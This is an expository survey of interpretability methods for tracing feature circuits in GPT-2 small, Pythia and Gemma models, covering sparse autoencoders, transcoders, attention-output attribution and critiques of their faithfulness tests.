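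In one respect, the score is more informative than Udell's ablation edges, which mixed a feature's persistence with what the layer computed. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries on the output of every attention layer and every MLP, as well as on the residual stream. For two features in successive residual dictionaries, the intermediate nodes are the attention and MLP outputs between them. Subtracting the effects that pass through these nodes leaves only the direct route along the residual stream. An edge between two residual features therefore measures persistence, and the edges into and out of the attention and MLP features measure what the layer computed.

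If all the slopes are total slopes, the 2024 formula subtracts one route twice on GPT-2 small. In Pythia models, a layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, but in GPT-2 the MLP receives the attention layer's output. This adds a route from u through attention and then the MLP to d. Both the attention term and the MLP term in the subtracted sum include this route. The 2025 version of the method holds every intermediate node constant during the backward pass, so the slope covers only the direct route and needs no subtraction.

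### Errors, thresholds and positions

The graph has to account for the part of the activity that the dictionaries miss, which was between 1% and 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues gave each SAE error its own node, one per dictionary and token position, and scored it the same way as a feature. If a prediction depends heavily on something that no feature describes, the graph shows a strong edge from an error node instead of omitting the dependence. However, nobody can interpret an error node, because it stands for a whole vector of 512 numbers.

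To compute these gradients, Marks and colleagues held the error, ε = x − x̂, fixed while taking the slope with respect to a feature, just as Udell's ablation left the error in place. If a program recalculated the error after changing a feature, the error would cancel the change, x would stay the same, and every feature would have a slope of zero. With ε fixed, the slope for feature i is ∂m/∂fᵢ = (∂m/∂x)·vᵢ, where vᵢ is the feature's direction.

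Two thresholds keep the graph to a manageable size. A feature or error stays only if the absolute value of its estimated effect on m exceeds a node threshold, and an edge stays only if its score exceeds an edge threshold. For their main example, Marks and colleagues set these at 0.1 and 0.01. They chose the values by hand so that a person could label all the nodes, so the size of a published graph depends partly on how many nodes someone is willing to label. The thresholds could remove many small contributions that add up to a large one.

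The scores also have to be combined across texts. When all the prompts follow one template, the third token plays the same role in each of them, so Marks and colleagues kept a separate node for each position and averaged over prompts. For ordinary text, they first summed each feature's effects over all positions, then averaged. Each feature then appears only once in the graph, whatever tokens it was active on, but the graph no longer shows which token influenced which. Opposite effects can also cancel, so a feature that contributes +0.3 at one token and −0.3 at another gets a score of zero and drops out. Kramár and colleagues avoided the same kind of cancellation between prompts by averaging absolute values, which loses the sign.

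### How well the graphs did on Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and m compared the probabilities the model gave the two verb forms. The prompts covered four sentence types, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers".

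To see how much of the behaviour a circuit accounts for, they replaced every node outside it with that node's average value over the dataset. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the result with only the circuit intact, m(M) is the full model's result, and m(∅) is the result with everything averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the averages.

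Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the behaviour. When Marks and colleagues built circuits from individual neurons, they needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. The 2025 version repeats the comparison on Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model, where the counts were about 500 feature nodes and 50,000 neurons. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuit also destroyed the model's performance on the task, whereas the same damage required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M.

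The comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are, as Marks and colleagues acknowledged, because an error node counts as one node but carries a whole vector. Removing the residual stream's error nodes made the circuits perform much worse, while removing only those of the attention and MLP layers had a smaller effect. The evaluation also skipped the first third of the model, on the grounds that early features respond to specific words and the test sentences used different words. That is reasonable, but it leaves untested the layers where the gradient estimates are least reliable.

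A more basic limitation is that this test checks nodes, not edges. It either keeps a whole node or replaces it with its average value, and it leaves every route between the kept nodes open, whether or not the graph has an edge there. A circuit could therefore score well even if every edge were wrong. The results are good evidence that the method finds features that matter for agreement. The evidence that it correctly measures which features influence which others is weaker, and is mostly that the graphs make sense to the people who read them.

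For one sentence type, agreement across a relative clause, they chose a circuit of 86 nodes and labelled all of them. The circuit has two routes to the right verb. In the first, features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural feed features that promote the matching verb forms. The second starts the same way, but features that detect the clause's boundaries help move the information to the clause's last word, where the model predicts the verb. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") shares more than 85% of its features with this one.

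That is a readable account of a grammatical mechanism, but the 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so about four-fifths of the behaviour depends on nodes it leaves out. The figure also looks odd given the claim that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the behaviour. That claim rests on an average over four sentence types, while the 0.21 comes from a single type. This may account for some of the gap, but Marks and colleagues don't explain it.

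Their best evidence for the nodes comes from a classifier they trained to tell professors from nurses. In the training biographies, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely heavily on gender. The researchers examined the 67 features in a circuit for this classifier and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing. The ablated features therefore had the effects their labels suggested, but this experiment doesn't test the edges either.

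### Five prompts on GPT-2 small

Udell and colleagues wanted an explanation of a single, ordinary prediction that a reader could turn into something like pseudocode. Every feature and every edge had to help explain why the model chose its next token. The published feature circuits seemed to them to fall short of this because their features were relevant but the edges between them explained little.

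They reimplemented the method of Marks and colleagues for GPT-2 small, with dictionaries for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. They used single prompts, with no second prompt for comparison. They scored each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, f·∂L/∂f. This is the negative of the attribution estimate of how zeroing the feature would change the loss. They kept the features with the largest scores at each stage, computed the edges between neighbouring ones, and corrected for routes through intermediate nodes.

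They wrongly describe those routes as confounding. A confounder is a common cause, such as a word that activates two features by separate routes. Here an upstream feature A changes B, and B changes C, so B is a mediator and A's influence through B is real. Subtracting that influence leaves the direct effect of A on C but doesn't correct any error in the total effect. A reader who took "confounding" literally might conclude that A has no influence on C when all of its influence passes through B.

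As a first check, they ran the method on "Copyright (C" with only the residual-stream dictionaries. The strongest structure in the result was one of the chains about words beginning with C that Udell had found by ablation. This agreement suggests the gradients were working as intended, but it doesn't make the chain a better explanation, since the C-word chains had done poorly in Udell's tests on new prompts.

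They then looked at the highest-scoring feature for each of five prompts and interpreted it using the tokens it promoted in that run. This is a causal measure and more relevant here than a list of texts on which the feature fires.

| Prompt | Model's top token | What the top feature promoted | Match, in their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")" 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" | Yes |
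| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan" 81% | Surnames of various Michaels | No |
| Make America Great | "Again" 95% | Capitalised transition words | No |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question" 6% | "Question" | Yes |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello" 9% | Code | No |

For each of the two matches, they traced the strongest incoming edge from each of the three kinds of dictionary. Two of the features that fed the closing-parenthesis feature had no clear meaning, and the third was about casual exclamations. The "question" feature was fed by the same exclamation feature, one of the same unclear features, and another feature without a clear meaning.

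Udell and colleagues argued that the last features before the output have to make sense, because features further back in the graph can't fix the explanation if they don't. The explanation failed at this first step on three of five prompts and at the second step on the other two. They concluded that SAEs, each trained to describe one place in the model, can't be joined into circuits that fully explain what the model does, and they thought a dictionary would have to span several layers to do that. They said the graphs can still be informative in smaller ways, such as by showing that a particular attention layer mattered for a token.

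### How much the failure shows

With two matches in five, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 5% to 85%. The small sample matters less than this wide interval suggests, because the goal was a method that could explain any ordinary prediction, and even a few clear failures are evidence against having achieved it.

These may not have been clear failures, because the test checks whether one feature predicts one token, while a model can combine several less specific features. For the basketball prompt, a feature that promotes the surnames of famous Michaels seems like a sensible part of an explanation, since a separate basketball feature could then select "Jordan". A feature for capitalised words could likewise plausibly contribute to "Again" in a slogan. Udell and colleagues did not report how much of the total effect came from the top feature. An uninformative top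 feature is a serious problem for the explanation if it carried 80% of the effect, but at 5% it would be only one small contribution among many. The target was also weak on two prompts. The model gave "hello" a probability of only 9%, just ahead of "it" at 7%, so there may have been no strong preference to explain.

The upstream results are more damaging, because they concern the two prompts on which the method had passed the first test. The same features were important for both prompts, and since a bracket and a line from *Hamlet* have little in common, those features probably do something general. The 2025 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes a similar problem in Gemma-2-2B, where features active mainly on the token that marks the start of a text had large effects and no readable meaning. Marks and colleagues left them out when they labelled their circuits. GPT-2 small may have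 such features too, but the five prompts aren't enough to establish it.

Comparing two prompts would have removed much of this general machinery. Nanda points out that any text activates many mechanisms at once, such as those that recognise English or expect a name, and that comparing two closely matched prompts cancels out the ones they share. The agreement circuits came from such pairs. Udell and colleagues compared each feature with zero, so a feature that supports every prediction equally could rank above the one that distinguishes "question" from "way". Zeroing can still give interpretable results. Marks and colleagues also used it on thousands of groups of similar contexts from ordinary text, and found that one group, in which Pythia-70M predicts "to", involved two separate mechanisms. They averaged over many contexts in each group, which a single prompt doesn't allow.

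The choice of prompts may also have made the task harder. Four of the five depend on remembering a fact or a famous phrase, whereas the clearest feature circuits in Pythia-70M concern grammar. Nanda expected gradient estimates to do badly where MLP layers do much of the computation, which may include recalling facts. The replication used the single-slope estimate, the less accurate of the two, and did not report checking the top edges with real ablations, so some of the edges with unclear meanings could be wrong. This is less of a concern for the features nearest the output, where few layers remain to distort the estimate.

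The case for dictionaries that span layers rests on a comparison with Anthropic's work, which used cross-layer transcoders to describe how a Claude model adds two-digit numbers. That work and the replication also differed in model, task and kind of dictionary, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* later brought cross-layer transcoders to GPT-2 small, but tested them on a task whose mechanism was already known. *proof of concept debugger for a small llm* extracted circuits without dictionaries that span layers, using SAEs placed after every layer of a model with the GPT-2 design. That model has only four layers and 64 dimensions and was trained on Shakespeare one character at a time, so it may be easy to explain by any method. The replication's five prompts show that a competent application of the 2024 method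 can produce a graph of GPT-2 small that its makers can't read, but not whether the dictionaries, the gradient estimates or the lack of a comparison prompt caused the problem.

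## Replacing the MLP layers with transcoders, so that connections can be read from weights (2024)

A gradient between two features holds only for the prompt it was computed on, mainly because of the MLP layers. An attention head is linear if its attention pattern is fixed, but each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons that each apply a nonlinear function to their input. One upstream feature changes the input of many neurons at once, and each neuron's response depends on everything else in the residual stream at that token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this problem by replacing each MLP with a wider, sparser network called a transcoder.

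To see the problem in symbols, let z be the activation of a feature before an MLP, z′ the activation of a feature after it, and y the MLP's output. The gradient estimate of the connection is

z · ∂z′/∂z = z · (∂z′/∂y) · (∂y/∂z)

The last factor changes with the text. An experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. But English surnames might activate that later feature just as well, and Polish surnames might not activate it on another prompt. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer, but doesn't explain what happens on any single prompt.

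### A sparse stand-in for the MLP

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, TC(x) = D z + c, with activations z = ReLU(E x + b), where x is the input to the MLP. Unlike an SAE, it is trained to predict the MLP's output rather than reconstruct x, using the loss ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The encoder vector eᵢ of feature i determines when the feature fires, and its decoder vector dᵢ is the direction it writes to the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues gave each transcoder 24,576 features and trained it on 60 million tokens of web text.

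A transcoder is itself an MLP, eight times as wide as the original. Ge and colleagues, who also introduced transcoders in 2024, argue that its nonlinearity is acceptable, unlike the original's, because of the sparsity penalty. Only a few dozen features are active on a token, and many have a meaning of their own. ReLU also leaves positive numbers unchanged, so an active feature's activation is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

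Transcoders seem to perform no worse than equally sparse SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two on one layer each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. With the same number of active features, replacing the MLP with a transcoder gave a prediction loss as low as, or lower than, replacing the MLP's output with an SAE's reconstruction of it. They had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, so the SAEs might have done better with a learning rate of their own. They also rated 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. That difference is too small to show an advantage.

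### The weight of an edge

Take feature j in the transcoder of some later layer. Its activation is ReLU(eⱼ·x + bⱼ), where x is the residual stream entering that layer's MLP. Since the stream is a sum, the MLP of an earlier layer k contributes eⱼ·MLPₖ to the total. If the transcoder for layer k is accurate, we can substitute its output:

eⱼ·MLPₖ ≈ eⱼ·(Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ) = Σᵢ zᵢ (dᵢ·eⱼ)

Each term in the last sum belongs to one upstream feature, which gives the edge:

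edge(i→j) = zᵢ · (dᵢ·eⱼ)

The dot product dᵢ·eⱼ depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input, whereas the activation zᵢ depends on the text.

Suppose upstream feature A has activation 4 and its dot product with the downstream encoder vector is 0.5, so it contributes 2.0. Feature B has activation 3 and a dot product of −0.4, so it contributes −1.2. If everything else, including the bias, adds 0.5, the downstream activation is 1.3. On another text, A's activation might be only 1, so it would contribute 0.5, but the weight between A and the downstream feature would still be 0.5.

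The edge is the upstream feature's contribution to the downstream feature's input, which can differ from the effect of ablating the upstream feature. In the first text, zeroing A would lower the sum to −0.7, which ReLU would turn into 0, so the activation would fall by 1.3 rather than 2.0. The derivation assumes that the downstream feature is active and leaves out the bias. It also treats layer normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which Dunefsky and colleagues measured on each prompt. This scale varies with the text, but it is the same for all edges into one feature at one token, so it doesn't change their ranking.

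The formula has the same form as the persistence term fᵢ(eⱼ·dᵢ) between neighbouring residual-stream dictionaries, but here the downstream feature is a step in a later MLP's computation and adds a new vector to the residual stream when it fires. The edge measures the direct effect of the earlier MLP's output on that feature, however many layers lie between them.

These fixed factors are the virtual weights of Elhage and colleagues, applied to features. One matrix multiplication per pair of layers computes them all, without running the model on any text. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same loss and the same kind of edge to study models of individual biological cells instead of language models.

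### Searching backwards from a feature

To explain why a feature fired on a particular prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues trace its largest contributions backwards:

1. Run the model on the prompt and choose a target feature at one token.
2. Compute the contribution of every earlier transcoder feature at that token, of every earlier attention head from each token it can attend to, and of the token's embedding.
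3. Keep the N largest contributions.
4. Make each of these a new target and find what contributed to it, counting only the part that goes on to reach the original target.
5. Keep the N best paths, repeat until they are long enough, and merge them into one graph.

The fourth step multiplies an earlier feature's activation by the weights along the path. Suppose an earlier feature C has activation 3 and a weight of 0.8 to feature A from the example above. C then contributes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 of A's activation of 4. A's weight to the target is 0.5, so C contributes 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 to the target through A. For a path through an attention head, the calculation also includes the head's fixed matrix and the attention weight on the source token.

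This search is greedy, so it misses a path if the first step back from the target is not among the top N contributions, even if many such paths add up to a large effect. The published algorithm also ranks contributions by signed value, not absolute value, so it would drop feature B, which contributes −1.2, if at least N features made positive contributions. The resulting graphs mostly show what supports a feature and rarely show what suppresses it.

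The weights also show which tokens directly excite a layer-0 feature. A feature's "de-embedding" lists the dot product of its encoder vector with the embedding of each of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens, and a higher value means the token would excite the feature more strongly. The top tokens for one layer-0 feature were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that it fires mainly on Polish surnames, although "chenko" is a Ukrainian ending and "oglu" a Turkish one. To interpret a feature in a later layer, they could find the layer-0 features with the largest weights to it and look at their de-embeddings.

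### Guessing what a feature means without seeing its texts

People usually interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. Someone who has done this will tend to find connections that fit that interpretation, so Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work from the connections first. They picked random features from the layer-8 transcoder of GPT-2 small and guessed what each one meant without seeing the words in any prompt. They could use activations and attributions on a prompt, but they identified prompts and tokens only by number. They read the passages that activated a feature most strongly only after settling on a guess.

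One of these was feature 355. Its activation exceeded 11 on 11 of 12,800 prompts, and the researchers began with token 37 of prompt 5,701, where it was 11.91. Two layer-0 features contributed strongly at that token, and the de-embeddings of both were variants of the semicolon. A layer-6 feature also contributed, and its largest weights from layer 0 came from the same two features. Token 37 was therefore probably a semicolon.

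The other paths led back to earlier tokens through attention heads. A feature at token 36 had de-embeddings such as "1973" and "1971", and one at token 31 had an opening parenthesis. At token 35 they found a layer-6 feature whose largest weights came from two layer-0 features, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins". They pieced together a sequence of an opening parenthesis, three unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon, and guessed that the feature they were studying fires on semicolons in academic citations. A second prompt again led to a semicolon, a year and a parenthesis, and also to a feature for tokens such as "Springer" and "Neuroscience". When they finally looked at the passages, the first prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the other strong examples fitted the guess too.

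A researcher could almost reconstruct the prompt from the active layer-0 features, because they reveal so much about individual words. In most of the studies, the researchers therefore also didn't allow themselves to check which layer-0 features were active, and could use only the fixed weights connecting to them. The table lists all nine studies from the appendix, with the researchers' own verdicts.

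| Feature | Layer-0 activity hidden | Guess | What the passages showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | No | Semicolons in citations | The same | Success |
| 235 | No | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 1447 | Yes | The word "All" | The same | Success |
| 6569 | Yes | "Told" or "said in an interview" | The same | Success |
| 4911 | Yes | "Though" or "although" opening a clause | The same | Success |
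| 6414 | Yes | Mostly unclear, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| 2725 | Yes | Not offering or providing something, perhaps in legal text | The same, in any text | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Yes | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A broader feature of local context | Failure |
| 9030 | Yes | Biology as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

Five of the nine attempts succeeded, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 21% to 86%. The grading is also debatable. Feature 6414 counts as a success because the researchers correctly predicted that it would be hard to interpret, while feature 9030 counts as a failure even though their guess of "biology" was partly right.

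The studies still give evidence about edges, which Marks and colleagues' node ablations couldn't, because wrong connections would have led to wrong guesses. A precise guess like "said in an interview" is unlikely to be luck. However, a correct guess requires only that the largest connections point to the right words, so it doesn't confirm the connections' sizes or prove that they are causal. Some of the evidence for feature 355 was that the prompt contained a parenthesis, a surname and a year, and a list of co-firing features might have suggested the same answer.

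### How the model picks a later year

The second test used a behaviour that others had already explained. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. They scored the model by the total probability it assigned to years after the start year minus the total for other years. The average score over 10,000 sentences was 81.7%.

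They used path patching, with start years ending in 01, to trace the behaviour to attention heads that carry the start year to the last token and to the MLPs of layers 8 to 11, which use it to favour years after it. When only this circuit received the real start year, the model still scored 72.7%. They then patched each of the 3,072 neurons in the layer-10 MLP, and most had almost no effect on the answer. No single neuron could compute greater-than, because a neuron adds one fixed pattern to the logits, scaled by its activation, and the right pattern differs for each start year. The ten most important neurons together computed it roughly, and the top 100 or 200 gave a sharper cutoff.

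Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to trace a single prompt. The most important features were in layer 10 and received their input through head 1 of layer 9, which is also in the earlier circuit. They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and looked at the layer-10 features whose activation varied most. The largest fixed weights into these features through that head came from layer-0 features whose top de-embeddings included two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is strong evidence that the weights carry information about the task.

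Like a neuron, a transcoder feature adds a fixed pattern to the logits, so it can't compute greater-than alone. But the computation is easier to interpret when it is split into features rather than neurons. Each of the three most variable features responds to start years in a certain range, raises the logits of years after that range and lowers those of years before it. Adding the outputs of a handful of such features gives an approximate greater-than.

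To compare the two accounts, the researchers ranked layer-10 features and neurons by how much their activations varied across the prompts. They kept the top k of each, set the rest to zero and measured the score. With fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. The score dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, feature 5,315. Removing it reversed the drop, but the transcoder still didn't match the original model.

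Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that feature 5,315 hurts performance because it raises all the year tokens about equally. That can't be the whole explanation, because they computed the score from a softmax over the year tokens alone, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves a softmax unchanged. The feature's boosts do vary somewhat, from roughly 0.75 to 1.1 logits, and it may also act through layer 11. The comparison might also look different with another ranking, because a neuron whose activation varies a lot may not affect the answer. Hanna and colleagues had instead ranked neurons by their measured effect. Researchers returned to this task in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders.

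### A graph in which every edge is linear

Ge and colleagues used transcoders to turn the whole model into one graph for a given prompt. They combined transcoders for the MLPs with SAEs for the attention outputs and the embeddings, and kept the attention pattern fixed. The nodes are the active features, and each edge from v to u has a constant weight k:

aᵤ = ReLU(Σᵥ kᵥᵤ aᵥ)

The leaves are the nodes with no inputs, which are the features of the word embedding, the position embedding and the SAE errors. For a target t, which can be a feature or an output logit, the attribution score of node v is aᵥ · ∂aₜ/∂aᵥ. Ge and colleagues proved that the leaves' scores add up exactly to the target's activation. Their proof replaces each active node with its inputs, step by step, until only leaves remain. This works because ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged, so an active node equals the sum of its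 inputs.

Here is a small case with two leaves, p = 2 and q = 1:

u = ReLU(1.5p − q) = 2

t = ReLU(0.5u + 0.4q) = 1.4

The slope of t with respect to p is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so p scores 1.5. The slope with respect to q is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so q scores −0.1. The scores add up to 1.4, as they should.

The formula for a node omits the bias that an actual transcoder's encoder has. If u has a bias of −0.5, its activation falls to 1.5 and the target's to 1.15. The slopes don't change, so p and q still contribute 1.4 in total. The remaining −0.25 is the bias times 0.5, the slope of the target with respect to u. The theorem is therefore correct only if each bias counts as a separate leaf. Ge and colleagues assign each bias its own contribution in an appendix, and Dunefsky and colleagues explicitly list biases among the leaves. The words of a prompt may therefore not account for all of a feature's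 activation, even with perfect transcoders.

Ge and colleagues also use the sum to judge a circuit. After removing unwanted nodes, they add up the scores of the remaining leaves to see how much of the target the circuit explains. They call this total the circuit's causal effect, and they see an advantage in not having to intervene in the model, because other heads can't compensate. But the sum keeps every ReLU in the state it had during the normal run. If we remove p from the example without the bias, the remaining score for the target is −0.1, an impossible activation for a feature. Recomputing the graph without p switches u off and gives t = 0.4. The scores show how the activation arose in the normal run, but not what would happen if part of the model were missing.

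### Pruning during the backward pass

The full graph has too many nodes to read. The standard way to shrink it, which Marks and colleagues used, is to delete low-scoring nodes after the backward pass. The remaining scores may then include credit for routes through deleted nodes. Ge and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Attribution, deletes nodes during the backward pass. Working back from the target, it sets a node's gradient to zero when the node's score falls below a threshold, so upstream nodes get no credit for routes through it.

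Suppose a feature contributes 0.3 to the target through a node that stays in the graph and 0.2 through a node that is later removed. The standard method gives the feature a score of 0.5, and Hierarchical Attribution gives it 0.3. With a threshold of 0.4, only the standard method would keep the feature, even though 40% of its score comes through the removed node.

Ge and colleagues compared the methods on only 20 sentences, all of the Mary-and-John type, at 30 thresholds. For the same number of remaining nodes, Hierarchical Attribution consistently recovered more of the answer's logit. However, they appear to have measured recovery with the leaf sum, which counts only routes through surviving nodes. This measure favours Hierarchical Attribution, which selects nodes by the same kind of credit. An ablation test on the original model would have been more independent.

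Another drawback of the published algorithm is that it keeps a node only if its score reaches a positive threshold, so it discards every feature that suppresses the target. Removing suppressors can make a circuit seem to explain more of the logit than it should. Comparing the score's absolute value with the threshold would fix this. Ge and colleagues found the suppressing "close bracket" feature in their bracket circuit by inspecting direct contributions rather than by using this algorithm.

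### What the transcoders miss

An edge between transcoder features describes the original model only to the extent that the transcoders approximate its MLPs. Ge and colleagues report the fit for each layer of GPT-2 small, and the table shows a selection. Removing an MLP's output raises the prediction loss, and the last column gives the share of that rise that is avoided when the transcoder replaces the MLP.

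| Layer | Variance explained | Active features per token | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 20 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 76.6% | 57 | 83.4% |
| 6 | 72.8% | 90 | 82.9% |
| 9 | 75.9% | 90 | 81.9% |
| 11 | 80.3% | 79 | 77.3% |

In the middle layers, the transcoders don't reproduce about a quarter of the variance in the MLP's output, and no edge can represent the missing part. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest adding error nodes, as Marks and colleagues did.

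The figures in the table are for one transcoder at a time, and errors can build up when several are used together. Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether the comma in a citation affects feature 355 by comparing "(Leisman, 1976;" with "(Leisman 1976;". The feature's activation was 12.5 with the comma and 12.1 without it, so the comma makes little difference. When they replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, both activations fell to about 4.9. The comma still made little difference, but the feature lost about 60% of its activation. The path search is less affected by these errors because it takes activations from the original model, where each transcoder receives the correct input.

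In another case, the transcoders lost most of a distinction that the model makes. Feature 235, the "caught" feature, fires when "caught" is a participle. Its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced the earlier MLPs, it was 16.5 and 9.0. A circuit built from these transcoders could correctly show that the feature depends on the word "caught" but miss most of what separates the two uses.

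Even a transcoder with no error might not compute its output the way the MLP does, because it is trained to match the MLP's output, and two networks can produce the same output by different steps. The fixed weights describe the transcoders exactly, but the claim that they also describe GPT-2 small needs support from interventions on the original model. Neither the blind studies nor the leaf sums provide that support.

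Transcoders also don't explain attention patterns, which the method holds constant. This limitation matters most for features that depend on context. In the failed study of feature 479, attention heads carried much of the input from many earlier tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues found that connections traced back through heads tended to be harder to interpret in their other studies too.

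## Following influence from one token position to another through attention (2024–2025)

Transcoders replace the MLP layers but leave the attention heads as they are, and only a head can carry a feature's influence from one token to another. To explain how a head connects two features, researchers need to know what it copies from the earlier token and why it attends to that token. To find what it copies, they can use a formula much like the one for transcoder edges. Explaining why it attends to that token is harder, because the answer depends on features at both tokens and because more attention to one token means less to the others.

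### What a head copies and where it looks

The part of a head that copies information is its value-output path. Suppose feature p is active at an earlier position j, and a downstream feature with encoder row e reads the head's output at position i. The head's fixed matrix W and its attention weight Aᵢⱼ then give

contribution = Aᵢⱼ · fₚ(j) · (e·W dₚ)

If the attention weight stays the same, doubling the upstream activation doubles the contribution.

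The query-key path determines the attention weight. Each head has a second fixed matrix, M, which it uses to compute a score for every pair of positions, sᵢⱼ = xᵢ·M xⱼ. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Replacing both vectors with their features splits the score into one term for each pair, with feature p at the current token (the query side) and feature r at the earlier one (the key side):

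sᵢⱼ = Σₚ Σᵣ fₚ(i) · fᵣ(j) · (dₚ·M dᵣ) + terms for biases and SAE errors

For example, suppose a head can attend to only two tokens. A key-side feature at the first token has activation 3, and a query-side feature has activation 2. The weight between them is 0.5, so the first token's score is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. The second token's score is 1, so the softmax gives the first token 88% of the attention. Another feature at the first token has activation 4, and its value-output weight to the downstream feature is 0.6, so it adds 0.88 × 4 × 0.6 ≈ 2.1 to the downstream feature.

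Switching off the key-side feature lowers the first token's score to 0, its attention to 27% and the contribution to 0.65. The copied feature hasn't changed, and a calculation that holds attention constant would attribute none of the contribution to the key-side feature. Raising the second token's score from 1 to 3 would also lower the contribution, to 1.2, although nothing at the first token has changed.

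Ge and colleagues wrote out both formulas for GPT-2 small and proposed using them in turn, first to trace a feature back through the value-output path with attention held constant, then to trace the scores behind the attention weights that mattered. They acknowledge that the first step explains little without also showing where the attention came from or that it hardly varies. The second step involves many more numbers. With one of Bloom's dictionaries, a single head has about 604 million possible feature pairs, though on a given text, 50 active features at each of two tokens produce only 2,500 terms.

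### Direct and recursive feature attribution

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, developed the value-output calculation into a tool for GPT-2 small. They trained one SAE per layer on the outputs of its 12 heads, before the layer mixes them together. Each head produces 64 numbers, and the SAE reads all 768 side by side. Its encoder row for a feature therefore splits into 12 slices, one per head:

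f = ReLU(w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … + w₁₂·z₁₂ + b)

Each product wₕ·zₕ is head h's contribution to the feature. Since zₕ is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, the product splits into a contribution from each token. This is called direct feature attribution. It is exact for the feature's input, given the attention pattern, and needs no ablation.

The recursive version repeats the calculation further back:

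1. Choose an active attention feature and find which earlier token contributed most to it.
2. Split that token's residual stream into the features of Bloom's dictionary, and find which of them contributed.
3. Split one of those features into contributions from the embeddings and from each earlier attention and MLP layer.
4. Split an earlier attention layer's contribution into its own SAE features, choose one, and start again from there.

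Kissane and colleagues traced a layer-10 feature at the last token of the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The largest contribution, 0.52, came from "is", while "Dave" contributed only 0.11. One of the residual features at "is" received input from a layer-2 attention feature that fires on the token after "Dave". The model had apparently copied information about Dave to "is" and then to the last token.

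The chosen residual feature contributed only 0.06 of the 0.52, less than half the SAE error's 0.13. The largest input to that feature came from the layer-5 MLP, where the method has to stop because an MLP isn't linear. The trace shows that this route exists, but most of the layer-10 feature's input came through other routes. Transcoders would allow the recursion to continue through the MLPs.

### What the 144 heads do

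Researchers often describe an attention head as having a single job, such as attending to the previous token. Kissane and colleagues checked whether this holds for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They measured how much of each feature's decoder direction lies in each head's slice, took the ten features most specific to each head, and read the texts that activated them.

In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Another 8 heads had only one or two exceptions, 4 seemed to have two jobs, and the remaining 118 had more. Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of heads do at least two different things. Counting the heads with minor exceptions as single-purpose would lower that to about 85%. The classification also depends on how broadly one defines a job. Kissane and colleagues counted a layer-5 head as having several because its features track different topics, but they acknowledge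 that "tracking the topic" could be a single job.

They confirmed one case without using SAEs. The features of head 2 in layer 10 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in a text and also completes web addresses. On test sets for the two tasks, ablating this head raised the prediction loss more than ablating any other head in the layer. One can therefore infer little about what passed along a path from knowing which head it runs through, unless one also knows the features.

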